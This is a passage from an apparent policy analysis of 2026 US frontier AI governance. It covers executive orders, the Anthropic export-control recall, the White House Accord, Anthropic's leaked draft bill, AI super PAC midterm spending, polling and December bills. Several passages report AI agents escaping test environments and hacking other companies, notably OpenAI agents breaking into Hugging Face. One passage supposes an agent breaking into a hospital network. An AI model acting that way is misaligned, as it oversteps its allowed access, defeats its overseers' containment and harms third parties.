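By the autumn of 2026 Congress had passed neither a frontier AI law nor an antitrust exemption, but the executive branch was already influencing which models companies released. In June President Trump invited developers to give the government early access to their strongest models. Ten days later his administration used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two of its models. In September six companies signed safety promises at the White House. Meanwhile, Anthropic was showing congressional offices a draft bill that would require the government to get a court order to stop a model.

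### The June executive order

On 21 May, Trump called off the signing of an earlier version of the executive order on AI, saying he did not want to "get in the way of" America's lead in AI, according to Binary Breakaway's *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (2026). He signed a revised version, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June. It opens with a refusal to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation". Much of the order is about computer security. It directs agencies to protect federal systems against attacks that use AI, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains.

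The order's main novelty for frontier developers was a voluntary framework under which they could give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. The National Security Agency, which conducts electronic spying and protects sensitive government networks, would run classified tests of what the models can do. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) called this the administration's first direct involvement in testing frontier models before release. The order explicitly rules out a licensing requirement, so a developer could in principle decline to take part and still release its model.

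Two articles published that week criticised the order for different reasons. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, thought it contained the basis of a workable system but should have been mandatory. Heath (2026), in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, objected that it relied on broad executive discretion and bypassed ordinary rulemaking, in which an agency publishes a proposed rule, takes comments and gives reasons that a court can review. An act of Congress could have met both objections, whereas Trump making the framework compulsory on his own would have met the first but made the second worse.

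### How export controls stopped two models

*The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* (Hendrix, 2026) describes how the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic on 12 June to halt foreign use of Mythos and Fable, its two most advanced models. Export controls restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners, including those inside the United States. A company that sells a model over the internet may not be able to reliably tell which users are foreign, so a ban on foreign use can force it to withdraw the model from everyone. Anthropic withdrew both models and restored them on 1 July, 19 days after the order.

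The Department did not need a new statute or a finding under the June order. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 also exempts most decisions under it from the usual requirements for public comment and judicial review. By comparison, the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders would be subject to a hearing, deadlines and eventually judicial review.

Some observers suspected a political motive. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a libertarian think tank, said the administration's priorities had apparently shifted to "taking down Anthropic", according to the institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026). The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* noted that the company was already fighting the Pentagon in court over being blacklisted as a supply chain risk. That dispute gives the suspicion some support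 but does not prove it, since Mythos was in fact unusually good at hacking. By the end of June, some people in the industry wished for regulation like President Biden's, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026).

### Whether this amounts to licensing

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI initially limited its release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), a Lawfare article published on 13 October, calls the administration's approach a "de facto" licensing system.

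No published federal rule in 2026 required developers to get approval before releasing a model. But after Anthropic lost its two best products for almost three weeks, developers had good reason to get the government's agreement first. Conner's label therefore fairly describes the pressure on companies, though a developer could have ignored the framework without breaking any law.

Under formal licensing, companies would at least have known what to expect, because a licensing statute normally specifies who must apply, what they must show, how long the agency has to decide and how to appeal. The administration had still not published its framework in October, and Conner lists basic questions that remained open, including which models it covered, who could see it, and whether it prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments. In November 2026, The Information reported in *Trump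 Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* that officials would not disclose more.

Requests like the one to OpenAI can slow a release without raising the antitrust problem, as long as officials ask each developer separately and the developers make no agreement among themselves. But the companies would rely on officials to treat them equally, and Anthropic had little reason to expect that after June.

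### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is the set of commitments that Trump called "morally binding" on 29 September. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for all AI, and Trump signed an executive order the same day directing federal agencies to use it, as The News International's *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives, formally introduces 'super intelligence'* (2026) reported. The order did not change the legal definition of AI.

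Six companies signed the Accord: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns Elon Musk's AI business. The executives at the White House meeting included Musk, Dario Amodei, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Sundar Pichai of Google, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Greg Brockman of OpenAI, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026).

Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the Accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The Accord describes four layers of oversight, which appear to be internal controls, internal audits, external audits and supervision by the company's board (Open Magazine, *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, 2026). Large companies already use this structure to manage financial risk. Whether it makes AI safer depends on what the controls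 require, because a company with weak procedures can still pass an audit of them.

*Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (Kanchwala, 2026) points out that the Accord creates no legally binding rules. A signatory that ignored it would risk embarrassment and the president's anger. The FTC might also be able to act against a company that falsely told customers it followed the Accord, because that could be a deceptive practice. Open Magazine reported that the White House was considering giving the commitments legal force. However, imposing a duty on every developer would almost certainly require an act of Congress.

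On 3 December the White House announced the first deadlines. Reuters (December 2026) reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that the six companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies will therefore choose auditors up to a month before they know the minimum standards the auditors are supposed to check.

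None of the reported commitments involves cooperation between competitors. Each company promises to supervise itself, and the Accord does not call for the companies to share information about risks or agree on when to release models. The Accord could not have given them antitrust immunity, because officials cannot grant that without authority from Congress. The antitrust risk in signing was small, since a promise to hire an auditor does not restrict output. The risk would be greater if the companies used the January standards to agree on a common waiting period before release.

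### The draft that Politico published

On 16 October Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the 37-page text never mentions Anthropic. But Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, soon confirmed that it had shared the draft with a few congressional offices. The draft was last edited on 29 September, the day of the White House meeting. It was unfinished, with an empty findings section, blanks for the fines, and alternative titles that included the AEGIS Act.

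The draft would make the largest developers publish safety plans, report dangerous incidents within days, and pay outside evaluators to assess their models every 180 days. It is stricter in one respect than the FRONTIER Act, the bipartisan House bill introduced in July, because it sets the threshold for a frontier model at 10^25 operations, a tenth of the usual figure, and counts later fine-tuning towards the total.

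| Subject | Anthropic's draft | FRONTIER Act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Frontier model | More than 10^25 operations | More than 10^26 operations |
| Outside evaluators | Register with the Commerce Department; no licence | Licensed verifiers for very large developers; unlicensed auditors for large ones |
| Who can stop a model | A federal court in Washington, at the Commerce Department's request | The Commerce Secretary, with court review later |
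| First order lasts | 45 days | Up to 45 days |
| State laws overridden | Safety disclosure, outside evaluation, incident reports, and state orders suspending a model over catastrophic risk | New catastrophic-risk rules on disclosure, audits and incident reports |
| Federal standards for evaluators | The Commerce Department could not set them | An Under Secretary of Commerce would write them |

The draft allows a court to block a model only if the risk is foreseeable and imminent and involves more than $1 billion in damage or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people (Stanciuc, 2026, in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). The danger must also come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The FRONTIER Act uses almost the same numbers and also requires an imminent risk. The bills differ mainly in who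 decides and how quickly.

If an evaluator discovered that a model already on sale was about to help someone release a dangerous virus, Anthropic's draft would give the evaluator three days to tell the Commerce Department. The Department would then have to assemble its own detailed case and petition the court, and the model could stay on sale until a judge ruled. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could order the company to stop selling the model as soon as the warning arrived, and the company could contest the order only afterwards.

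### The objections and Anthropic's reply

AI safety groups, often Anthropic's allies in Washington, led the criticism of its draft bill. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Nathan Calvin of Encode, which had given the FRONTIER Act qualified praise in July, said the draft made him "viscerally angry".

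#### Stopping a model

The judge would decide every question "without deference" to the Commerce Department or the evaluators, and would have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Calvin pointed out that the draft does not tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model available. A judge would probably consider that harm anyway, since it is the reason for the petition, but listing only the harms of blocking the model would help the developer's lawyers.

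The draft also bars other federal agencies and officials from suspending a model. Critics said this could make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is today. The FRONTIER Act contains a similar restriction for imminent catastrophic risk, but it lets the Secretary act quickly.

Cimino replied that the power to halt a model is substantial and that a court should guard against its abuse, but that the bar "can't be so high that the power never gets used". He compared the procedure to how the government handles urgent dangers in workplaces, and said the procedure would not replace export controls or other national security powers. If so, the Commerce Department could still do what it did in June without asking a judge, and the draft would give Anthropic less protection than its critics thought.

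The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, rejects the workplace comparison because a mistake with frontier AI might be impossible to undo. He notes that workplace law lets a court issue a temporary order before the employer has notice. He wants the government to stop a dangerous model first and argue later, under a formal procedure that the developer can quickly challenge. He takes the risk of abuse seriously, but thinks Anthropic put its business interests first.

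#### Evaluators who need no licence

Evaluators could certify themselves, and the developer could pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". The ban on result-based fees would not prevent this, because a lenient evaluator could expect the developer to hire it again. Mowshowitz added that an evaluator chosen by the developer might be the government's only source of information from inside the company, so a weak evaluation could leave the Commerce Department with no evidence to take to court.

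The FRONTIER Act would have some of the same trouble with its unlicensed auditors, but it would not rely on them to judge whether a developer's safety framework was good enough.

#### State laws and future rules

Like the FRONTIER Act, the draft would override the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois but not child-safety laws. It goes further by barring state legislatures and courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risk. The Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, so only Congress could strengthen the rules later. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute said that a law overriding state safety rules should at least create a federal system "that can evolve in time".

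Anthropic conceded most on this point. Cimino said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it to make clearer that states keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating developers' ability to shut down their models. He defended some preemption as necessary for a deal, because some members of Congress are reluctant to pass any AI bill that does not also constrain regulation.

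Cimino was less definite about the other complaints. He said Anthropic had taken the thresholds of $1 billion and 50 people from California law, and that it was "probably time to re-evaluate" them. He promised only to keep discussing model blocking.

### Compared with what Anthropic said in June

In June Anthropic publicly asked for the government to have the power to block AI releases and for mandatory tests covering cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Quartz (2026) reported that the company also said state AI rules should stay in force unless Congress passed a law at least as rigorous as Anthropic's proposal.

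The October draft kept the outline of that plan but weakened the parts that would have constrained Anthropic most. It would still require outside evaluation, but the evaluators would need no licence. In July Amodei had wanted a regulator that could block releases from its first day. Under the draft, the government could still get a model blocked, but the agency could not do it alone. The draft would also override state laws without setting the "very strong federal standard" that Cimino said Anthropic had demanded since 2024.

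The clause on outside evaluation was especially awkward because Anthropic was supporting a Massachusetts bill that requires independent evaluators, despite OpenAI's objections, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*. The leaked federal draft would probably have overridden that requirement. Cimino's promise to protect the states' role in setting standards for evaluators may have been meant to resolve the conflict.

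The June export-control episode probably explains much of the change. Hashim called the draft the work of a company that "has been targeted by a capricious executive branch". Anthropic had lost two models to an order it could not easily challenge, so it had an obvious reason to want a judge involved. Protecting developers from arbitrary government action is a legitimate aim, and Thierer, who wants much less regulation than Anthropic does, was also worried about such action. But the protection would cover every developer, including reckless ones.

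The draft also contained nothing about slowing down. Amodei had published his essay on pacing 17 days before the last edit, and Cimino said its ideas were so new that Anthropic was still working out whether and how to turn them into legislation. Amodei offered a fuller legislative plan in November.

### Companies as authors of legislation

Anthropic, like anyone, was free to draft a bill. Cimino said federal policymakers had wanted to see the company's proposal written as legislation. A congressional office may have only one or two people working on technology, while a frontier developer employs specialists who know how models fail. Their knowledge improved parts of the bill. Hashim, one of the bill's harshest critics, preferred it to the FRONTIER Act on company security, containment failures and the risks of automated AI research.

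Specific wording is also easier to criticise than a general promise. When Anthropic said in June that it favoured a power to block dangerous models, few people asked who would hold that power or what they would have to prove. The draft bill specified both, and safety groups disagreed with those provisions.

The argument against letting a company draft legislation is that its interests shape the text along with its expertise. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors had published a draft for comment before introducing their bill, but Anthropic showed its text privately to a few offices, so the people most likely to object could not do so until Politico published it. Mowshowitz worried that even a rejected draft could anchor legislators' expectations by suggesting how little the most safety-minded developer would accept. Merchant (2026), who objects to AI companies writing their own laws at all, called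 the bill "a bad joke" in *We cannot under any circumstances let AI firms govern the future*.

The leak is some evidence for the critics' view of the process. Anthropic promised to change the clause on state laws within four days of publication, although the draft had existed since at least late September. That does not mean the company intended to deceive anyone. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026), Amodei said on 7 December that some congressional offices had requested the text, that his team had gone beyond its intended task, and that he had not read the document. In October, Cimino had described the same draft as a translation of the company's published ideas. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, and the offices that received the draft could not have known that Anthropic's chief executive had not approved its wording.

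## Campaign money, public opinion and the 2026 midterm elections

While Anthropic was drafting a bill for Congress, its executives and their competitors were spending money to influence who would be elected to it. AI super PACs, which cannot legally coordinate their spending with candidates, spent $79 million on races for 68 House and Senate seats in 2026, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026). In November, Democrats won both chambers, and most of the Republicans AI groups had backed in close races lost. But Republicans lost close races across the country, so these defeats are weak evidence about the effect of AI money.

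### Leading the Future

The largest network, Leading the Future, launched in August 2025, the month after the Senate rejected the moratorium on state AI laws. It planned to spend $100 million. Fortune (2025) reported that it would support friendly politicians in both parties and oppose those it thought were holding the industry back. Its main aim is a single national framework that overrides stricter state laws.

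Four people gave nearly all of the $75.5 million that the lead committee had reported raising to the Federal Election Commission (FEC) by 31 March 2026. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, had given $25 million each, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026). Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna had given $12.5 million each. In April the network announced a total of $140 million for itself and its affiliates, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Part of the difference may belong to Build American AI, an affiliated nonprofit that does not have to name its donors.

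Leading the Future passes money to Think Big, which spends on Democratic candidates, and American Mission, which supports Republicans. It copied this arrangement from Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's network. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a page that tracks the group's FEC filings, puts the group's total spending at $37.6 million across 50 races. Half of that supported Republicans and 28 per cent supported Democrats. The remaining 22 per cent, $8.2 million, paid for attacks on one Democrat, Alex Bores of New York.

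The most it spent supporting any candidate was $5.2 million, for Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. It spent between $1 million and $1.5 million on each of several other candidates in both parties, including the Democrats Ritchie Torres in New York and Ben McAdams in Utah and the Republican Julia Letlow in Louisiana. It also funded a committee supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, where politicians were fighting over state AI laws, according to WYSU (2026).

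### Public First, Meta and smaller groups

Public First, the main rival network, wants stronger safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic announced a $20 million donation to the network's nonprofit, Public First Action, which "opposes federal efforts to freeze state progress without adequate federal safeguards". Anthropic said it did not want to "sit on the sidelines" while groups opposed to regulation raised vast sums. A spokesman says Public First Action may spend the donation only on educating the public about AI policy, not on elections.

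The nonprofit Public First Action has ties to three super PACs: Public First PAC, which is bipartisan; Jobs and Democracy, which supports Democrats; and Defending Our Values, which supports Republicans. Public First PAC raised about $3.4 million between April and June, much of it from Anthropic's executives and employees, and passed $3.3 million to Jobs and Democracy, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). Dario Amodei gave $1 million. Public First Action does not disclose its donors, so the public cannot trace all of the network's money to its source.

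Fortune (2026) reported that by late June, groups favouring more safety rules had spent nearly $28 million and groups favouring lighter regulation had spent $22 million. The groups favouring more rules therefore outspent their opponents in the primaries, mainly because of how much they spent on Bores, contrary to their common description as underfunded.

The two networks disagree less than their advertising suggests. Both accept some federal rules, including protections for children, and they differ most over whether Congress should override state laws. Neither lists an antitrust exemption among its main aims, so a donation from either is a poor guide to a politician's view of one. Leading the Future's own donors might disagree about an exemption, since Andreessen Horowitz distrusts agreements among powerful companies and OpenAI has supported the idea of pacing.

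Meta paid for two committees of its own, Forge the Future and Making Our Tomorrow. They had spent $1.6 million by 6 March, according to *AI PAC Independent Expenditures* (2026). By 22 June the total had risen only to $1.9 million, according to *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* (2026). Meta had opposed California's SB 1047 and supported the 2025 moratorium, so its aims were closer to Leading the Future's than to Public First's.

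Other groups joined later. Innovation Council Action, which opposes regulation, pledged about $100 million, according to The Next Web (2026). Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative group, supported Republican Senate candidates. The Guardrails Alliance, which describes itself as a group of workers and activists who want stronger AI rules, spent money to oppose a Republican in North Carolina.

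### Alex Bores and New York's 12th district

Bores, a former computer engineer and a member of the New York State Assembly, co-wrote the RAISE Act, the state's law on frontier developers. He ran in the Democratic primary of 23 June 2026 for the Manhattan seat that Jerry Nadler was giving up. The district is safely Democratic, so the primary would effectively choose its next representative. Leading the Future made Bores its main target because of the RAISE Act.

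Published totals for the race vary depending on which groups they count. Leading the Future spent $8.15 million against Bores, and groups linked to Anthropic spent $19.26 million supporting him, according to FEC data summarised in AInauten's *The $27 million AI proxy war over Alex Bores*. Sataua puts Public First's share of the support at about $15 million. A super PAC backed by Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor, spent $10 million supporting Micah Lasher, Nadler's chosen successor, according to NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary*. In all, outside groups spent more than $40 million, the most in any House primary of the year.

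Lasher won with 39.1 per cent of the vote to Bores's 35 per cent.

There are good reasons to doubt that Leading the Future's money decided the race, though the group could count the result as a victory. The groups supporting Bores spent slightly more than Leading the Future and the Bloomberg-backed group combined. Lasher also had Nadler's endorsement, which is valuable in a district that had elected Nadler for decades. Lasher had campaigned on AI safety too, so the $8 million Leading the Future spent did not replace a supporter of regulation with an opponent. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) doubted that the result would scare future candidates away from the subject.

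The spending may have had more effect on politicians who were not running in New York. Molly White, who tracks technology companies' political spending, argued in Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) that one junior member would have little influence over AI law, and that both networks mostly wanted to send a message to other candidates. Bores had warned that the attacks would deter state and federal lawmakers from regulating AI, as Newsday (2026) reported. But a legislator watching the race could have learned that writing an AI safety law can attract $8 million in hostile advertising and more than twice that in support.

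Adam Kovacevich, who heads the technology industry group Chamber of Progress, told Fortune that Bores's backers had wanted to say they elected "a vocal AI regulation champion". Bores lost, but Leading the Future had shown only that such a candidate could lose narrowly in a crowded primary.

### Advertisements that leave out AI

An industry group can help a candidate without persuading voters to share its views on AI. Before the Texas primary in March, American Mission spent about $372,000 on an advertisement calling Chris Gober, a Republican running for the House, a "Trump conservative" and "MAGA warrior". The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that the advertisement did not mention AI explicitly and referred only to investing in technology to "defeat China". Gober won the nomination.

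Gober's victory is no evidence that Texans wanted lighter AI regulation, because the advertisement was not about that. The advertisement may still have affected policy, since Gober knew who had paid for it and what they wanted. Likewise, money spent on a candidate who is certain to win cannot change the result, but it can earn goodwill with a future member of Congress.

This kind of spending also makes a network look more powerful than it is. Fairshake claimed that the candidates it backed won about 92 per cent of their races in 2026. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that it had won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive races. A network that mostly backs favourites can report a high success rate in almost any year.

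After the primaries, Leading the Future became more cautious. By 26 October it had spent only $7.4 million on general-election races, although it had $34 million available. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, links the AI groups' change of tactics to a backlash in both parties. The network spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, and had just over $20 million left at the end, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. In October Sam Altman of OpenAI, whose president was one of the largest donors, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

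### The Democratic victory

Lee (2026) reported in *Democrats Have Secured the Largest House Majority in More Than 30 Years* that Democrats had won 260 House seats by 4 December, with two races undecided. They will have at least 87 more seats than the Republicans, the largest majority since the election of 1990. Altimari and Lesniewski (2026) reported in *Mary Peltola unseats Republican Sen. Dan Sullivan in Alaska* that Democrats gained nine Senate seats, giving them a caucus of 56 to the Republicans' 44. The Democratic caucus is four short of the 60 votes needed to end debate.

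The new members take their seats in January 2027. Until then Republicans keep control of both chambers and their committees.

Susan Collins of Maine, one of the defeated senators, had joined the amendment that removed the moratorium in 2025. The AI industry did not punish her for this, and Alliance for a Better Future spent $810,000 supporting her, but she lost to a Democrat.

### Did AI money win or lose races?

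The table shows how candidates fared in competitive general elections where AI groups spent money. The sums come from Sataua and from White's *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (2026). Other trackers' figures differ slightly, partly because their counts end on different dates.

| Race | AI money | Winner |
| --- | --- | --- |
| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future: $4.8 million for Darline Graham (R) | Annie Andrews (D) |
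| Montana, 1st district | Leading the Future: $590,000 for Aaron Flint (R) | Sam Forstag (D) |
| North Carolina, 1st district | Leading the Future: $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R), in the primary; Guardrails Alliance: $612,000 against her | Don Davis (D) |
| Florida, 25th district | Leading the Future: $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz (D); Public First: $857,000 for Scott Singer (R) | Jared Moskowitz (D) |
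| Colorado, 8th district | Public First: $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R) | Manny Rutinel (D) |
| Alabama, 2nd district | Public First: $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R), in the primary | Shomari Figures (D) |
| Nebraska, Senate | Public First: $274,000 for Pete Ricketts (R) | Pete Ricketts (R) |
| Michigan, Senate | Alliance for a Better Future: just over $1 million for Mike Rogers (R) | Abdul El-Sayed (D) |
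| Maine, Senate | Alliance for a Better Future: $810,000 for Susan Collins (R) | Troy Jackson (D) |

A candidate's party predicts these results much better than the source of the AI money does. The Democrat won every race except the one in Nebraska, where the main challenger was an independent. Leading the Future won in Florida, where it backed a Democrat, and lost the three races where it backed Republicans. Public First also lost when it backed Republicans in Florida and Alabama, and won in Colorado, where it opposed a Republican.

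There is little sign that candidates backed by Leading the Future did worse than similar candidates without its support, so Public First overstated the result when it called the election "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". Republicans also lost Senate races in Ohio and Texas, where White lists spending by the cryptocurrency industry but none by AI groups. A network that gave half its money to Republicans was bound to lose many close races in such a year. Gioino (2026), in *'This might just be the biggest defeat for big money in politics'*, describes defeats for several kinds of large donors, including the loss of Elon Musk's preferred candidate in Texas.

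White's widely quoted finding that crypto and AI groups backed the losing side in nine of twelve competitive races also needs careful interpretation, because it combines the two industries. Crypto groups spent $64 million on the Ohio race alone.

South Carolina offers the strongest evidence of a backlash. Leading the Future's support for Graham gave Andrews a line of attack. Andrews called her "Data Center Darline" and won by 51.1 per cent to 46.7. But Democrats also took Senate seats in Kansas and Mississippi, which are just as hard for them to win, so the AI money may have lost Graham votes without changing the result.

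### Data centres and the rest of the election

Leading Democrats did not credit AI for their victory. Chuck Schumer, their Senate leader, said they had concentrated on the "costs, corruption, and chaos" that he blamed on Trump. In *What the midterm election results mean for the future of Democrats*, Mesa (2026) points to Trump's erratic leadership and strong candidates on the Democratic side. Altimari and Lesniewski mention anger over food and fuel prices in Alaska, one of the nine states where a Senate seat changed hands.

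Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, gives AI a larger role, arguing that anger about data centres helped fuel Democratic victories. Local ballot measures provide the most direct evidence of that anger, because a vote on a measure is not also a choice between parties. Stan reports that voters went against data centres in 40 of 41 such measures.

This was a clear defeat for the AI industry, but on a different subject from the bills in Congress. Someone may vote against a data centre because of electricity costs, water or noise, and have no opinion on whether the Commerce Department should license auditors of frontier models.

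### What Americans told pollsters

Most Americans polled about AI itself are worried. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five national polls from 2026. Between 55 and 77 per cent of adults, depending on the question's wording, said AI was moving too fast or should slow down. Democrats were more worried than Republicans. In a narrower survey of voters, reported in *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026), half said "too fast".

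Two September polls give more detail. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) describes the results of a poll by AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research organisation at the University of Chicago. The other poll, *Trump and AI* (2026), surveyed 1,007 likely voters online on 15 and 16 September, with a margin of error of 4 points. It began three days after Amodei called for a slowdown.

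| Question | Poll | Overall | By party |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Is AI developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right speed? | AP-NORC, US adults | Too fast 64%; about right 27%; too slow 8% | Majorities of both parties said too fast |
| "Which do you prioritize most when it comes to AI?" | *Trump and AI*, likely voters | Safety 76%; innovation 12%; not sure 11% | Safety: Democrats 80%, Republicans 73%, independents 77% |
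| Do you approve of Trump's handling of AI policy? | *Trump and AI*, likely voters | Approve 19%; disapprove 52%; not sure 29% | Approve: Democrats 4%, Republicans 40%, independents 15% |

About eight in ten adults in the AP-NORC poll also said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China, the main reason Trump and Mike Johnson gave for refusing a slowdown.

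Support for regulation looks even higher when the question is vague. In a Quinnipiac poll cited in Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026), 91 per cent of Americans said the country should establish safety guardrails for AI, and 74 per cent said they did not trust the leaders of AI companies. But "guardrails" could mean a licensing regime, the FRONTIER Act or the voluntary White House Accord, so a senator could support any of them and claim to agree with the 91 per cent.

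None of these questions concerned antitrust law, so the answers do not show what people would think of an exemption. Someone who wants AI to slow down might welcome an agreement between OpenAI and Anthropic to delay their models. But that person might also be among the 74 per cent who distrust the people who would make the agreement, and might prefer the government to order the delay.

### Why a popular policy can fail

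Legislators have little reason to fear majority support for AI regulation if few voters would change their vote over it. Suppose 300,000 people vote in a House race, and three quarters of them want strict rules for AI developers. If one person in 100 on each side would change their vote over the issue, a candidate who opposes the rules loses 2,250 votes and gains 750, a net loss of 0.5 per cent of the votes cast. A super PAC that likes the candidate's position could spend $1 million on advertisements about taxes or crime, and the candidate might reasonably expect those to win more votes than the position loses.

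If one person in ten would change their vote, the candidate would lose a net 15,000 votes, and few candidates would take the money on those terms. The two cases have the same number of people who want regulation and differ only in how much those people care about it compared with everything else.

The evidence on how much voters cared about AI policy in 2026 is mostly indirect. *Trump and AI* reports that only 2 per cent of likely voters were unsure about Trump's performance as president, but 29 per cent of likely voters, and 42 per cent of Republicans, were unsure about his AI policy. Voters who are unsure about a policy are unlikely to choose a senator because of it.

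Voters who do care also need to know which candidate agrees with them. AP-NORC found that few Americans thought either party would handle AI better, even though 67 per cent disapproved of how Trump was handling it. In New York's 12th district, Democrats who wanted AI safety rules could vote for either leading candidate.

Still, AI was a bigger issue by November than it had been in the spring. Andrews used data centres in her slogan, which suggests she thought voters cared about them. Alliance for a Better Future paid for an advertisement in Kansas that openly promoted AI, whereas the earlier one in Texas had avoided the subject. Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent, said after the election that AI had become "a major campaign issue all over the country". He is not neutral, since he wants Congress to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence.

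Some members of Congress became bolder after the election. Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, called for a pause and for a joint committee on AI safety modelled on the one that oversaw nuclear technology after 1946. In the House, the Democrats George Whitesides and Don Beyer and the Republican Nathaniel Moran formed a caucus on AI safety. The election probably explains only part of this, since neither Sanders nor Slotkin was up for re-election in 2026, and Whitesides and Moran had both sponsored AI bills before the election.

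Thomas Massie, a Kentucky Republican who is leaving the House, thought the industry's money would matter more than any of this. "I don't think Congress will ever bite the hand that feeds it," he wrote. Leading the Future still has about $20 million, and the next House primaries are little more than a year away.

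## The bills before Congress in December 2026 and what each would need to pass

Two Democrats and a Republican in the House released the text of the SAFE AI Act, a new bill on frontier AI, on 2 December 2026. Senator Adam Schiff introduced another, the MONITOR Act, a day later. Representative Lori Trahan had already revised the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill from July. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, call the two new bills the strongest and most comprehensive so far.

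All three bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to run evaluations of advanced models and would let the government block dangerous ones. They differ on who tests the models and whether developers need permission before releasing them. The current Congress ends on 3 January, so the sponsors are mostly setting out positions for the next one, in which Democrats will control both chambers and President Trump will still have a veto.

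### The SAFE AI Act

Democrats Sara Jacobs of California and Don Beyer of Virginia and Republican Celeste Maloy of Utah published an outline of their Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Act on 19 November and asked for comments. The bill would require frontier developers to write safety frameworks, report incidents and disclose more about their work, with civil penalties for violations.

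In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), the sponsors gave somewhat different reasons for the bill. Jacobs said that companies were writing their own rules while their models broke out of test environments and hacked other companies. Maloy wanted developers to show that "they've done their homework" before a model goes into wide use, and liked that the bill left Utah free to set its own safeguards. Beyer emphasised experts' warnings and said the three were working with the committees that would have to handle the bill.

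Under the December text, government evaluators would work inside the AI companies and test each model before the company released it or used it internally. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block the release of any model that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

Testing before internal use addresses a gap that the July breach exposed. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face escaped from a test environment, so a rule that took effect only at a model's release would have applied too late. Evaluators inside the company might not have prevented the escape either, since it happened during a test similar to those they would run. But they could have checked how well OpenAI had sealed the environment, and the government would probably have heard about the breach sooner.

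The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. If an AI agent broke into a hospital's network without being told to, for instance, the hospital could sue the developer even if it had never been the developer's customer. This goes beyond Josh Hawley's recklessness standard if the hospital does not have to prove that the developer was careless.

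The bill's main weakness is its timetable. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the other measures would start 18 months after the bill became law. Even if Trump signed it in January 2027, they would not apply until July 2028. That is later than the period that worried Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who in September 2026 was concerned about what AI agents might do within 6 to 12 months.

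### The power to limit growth in capabilities

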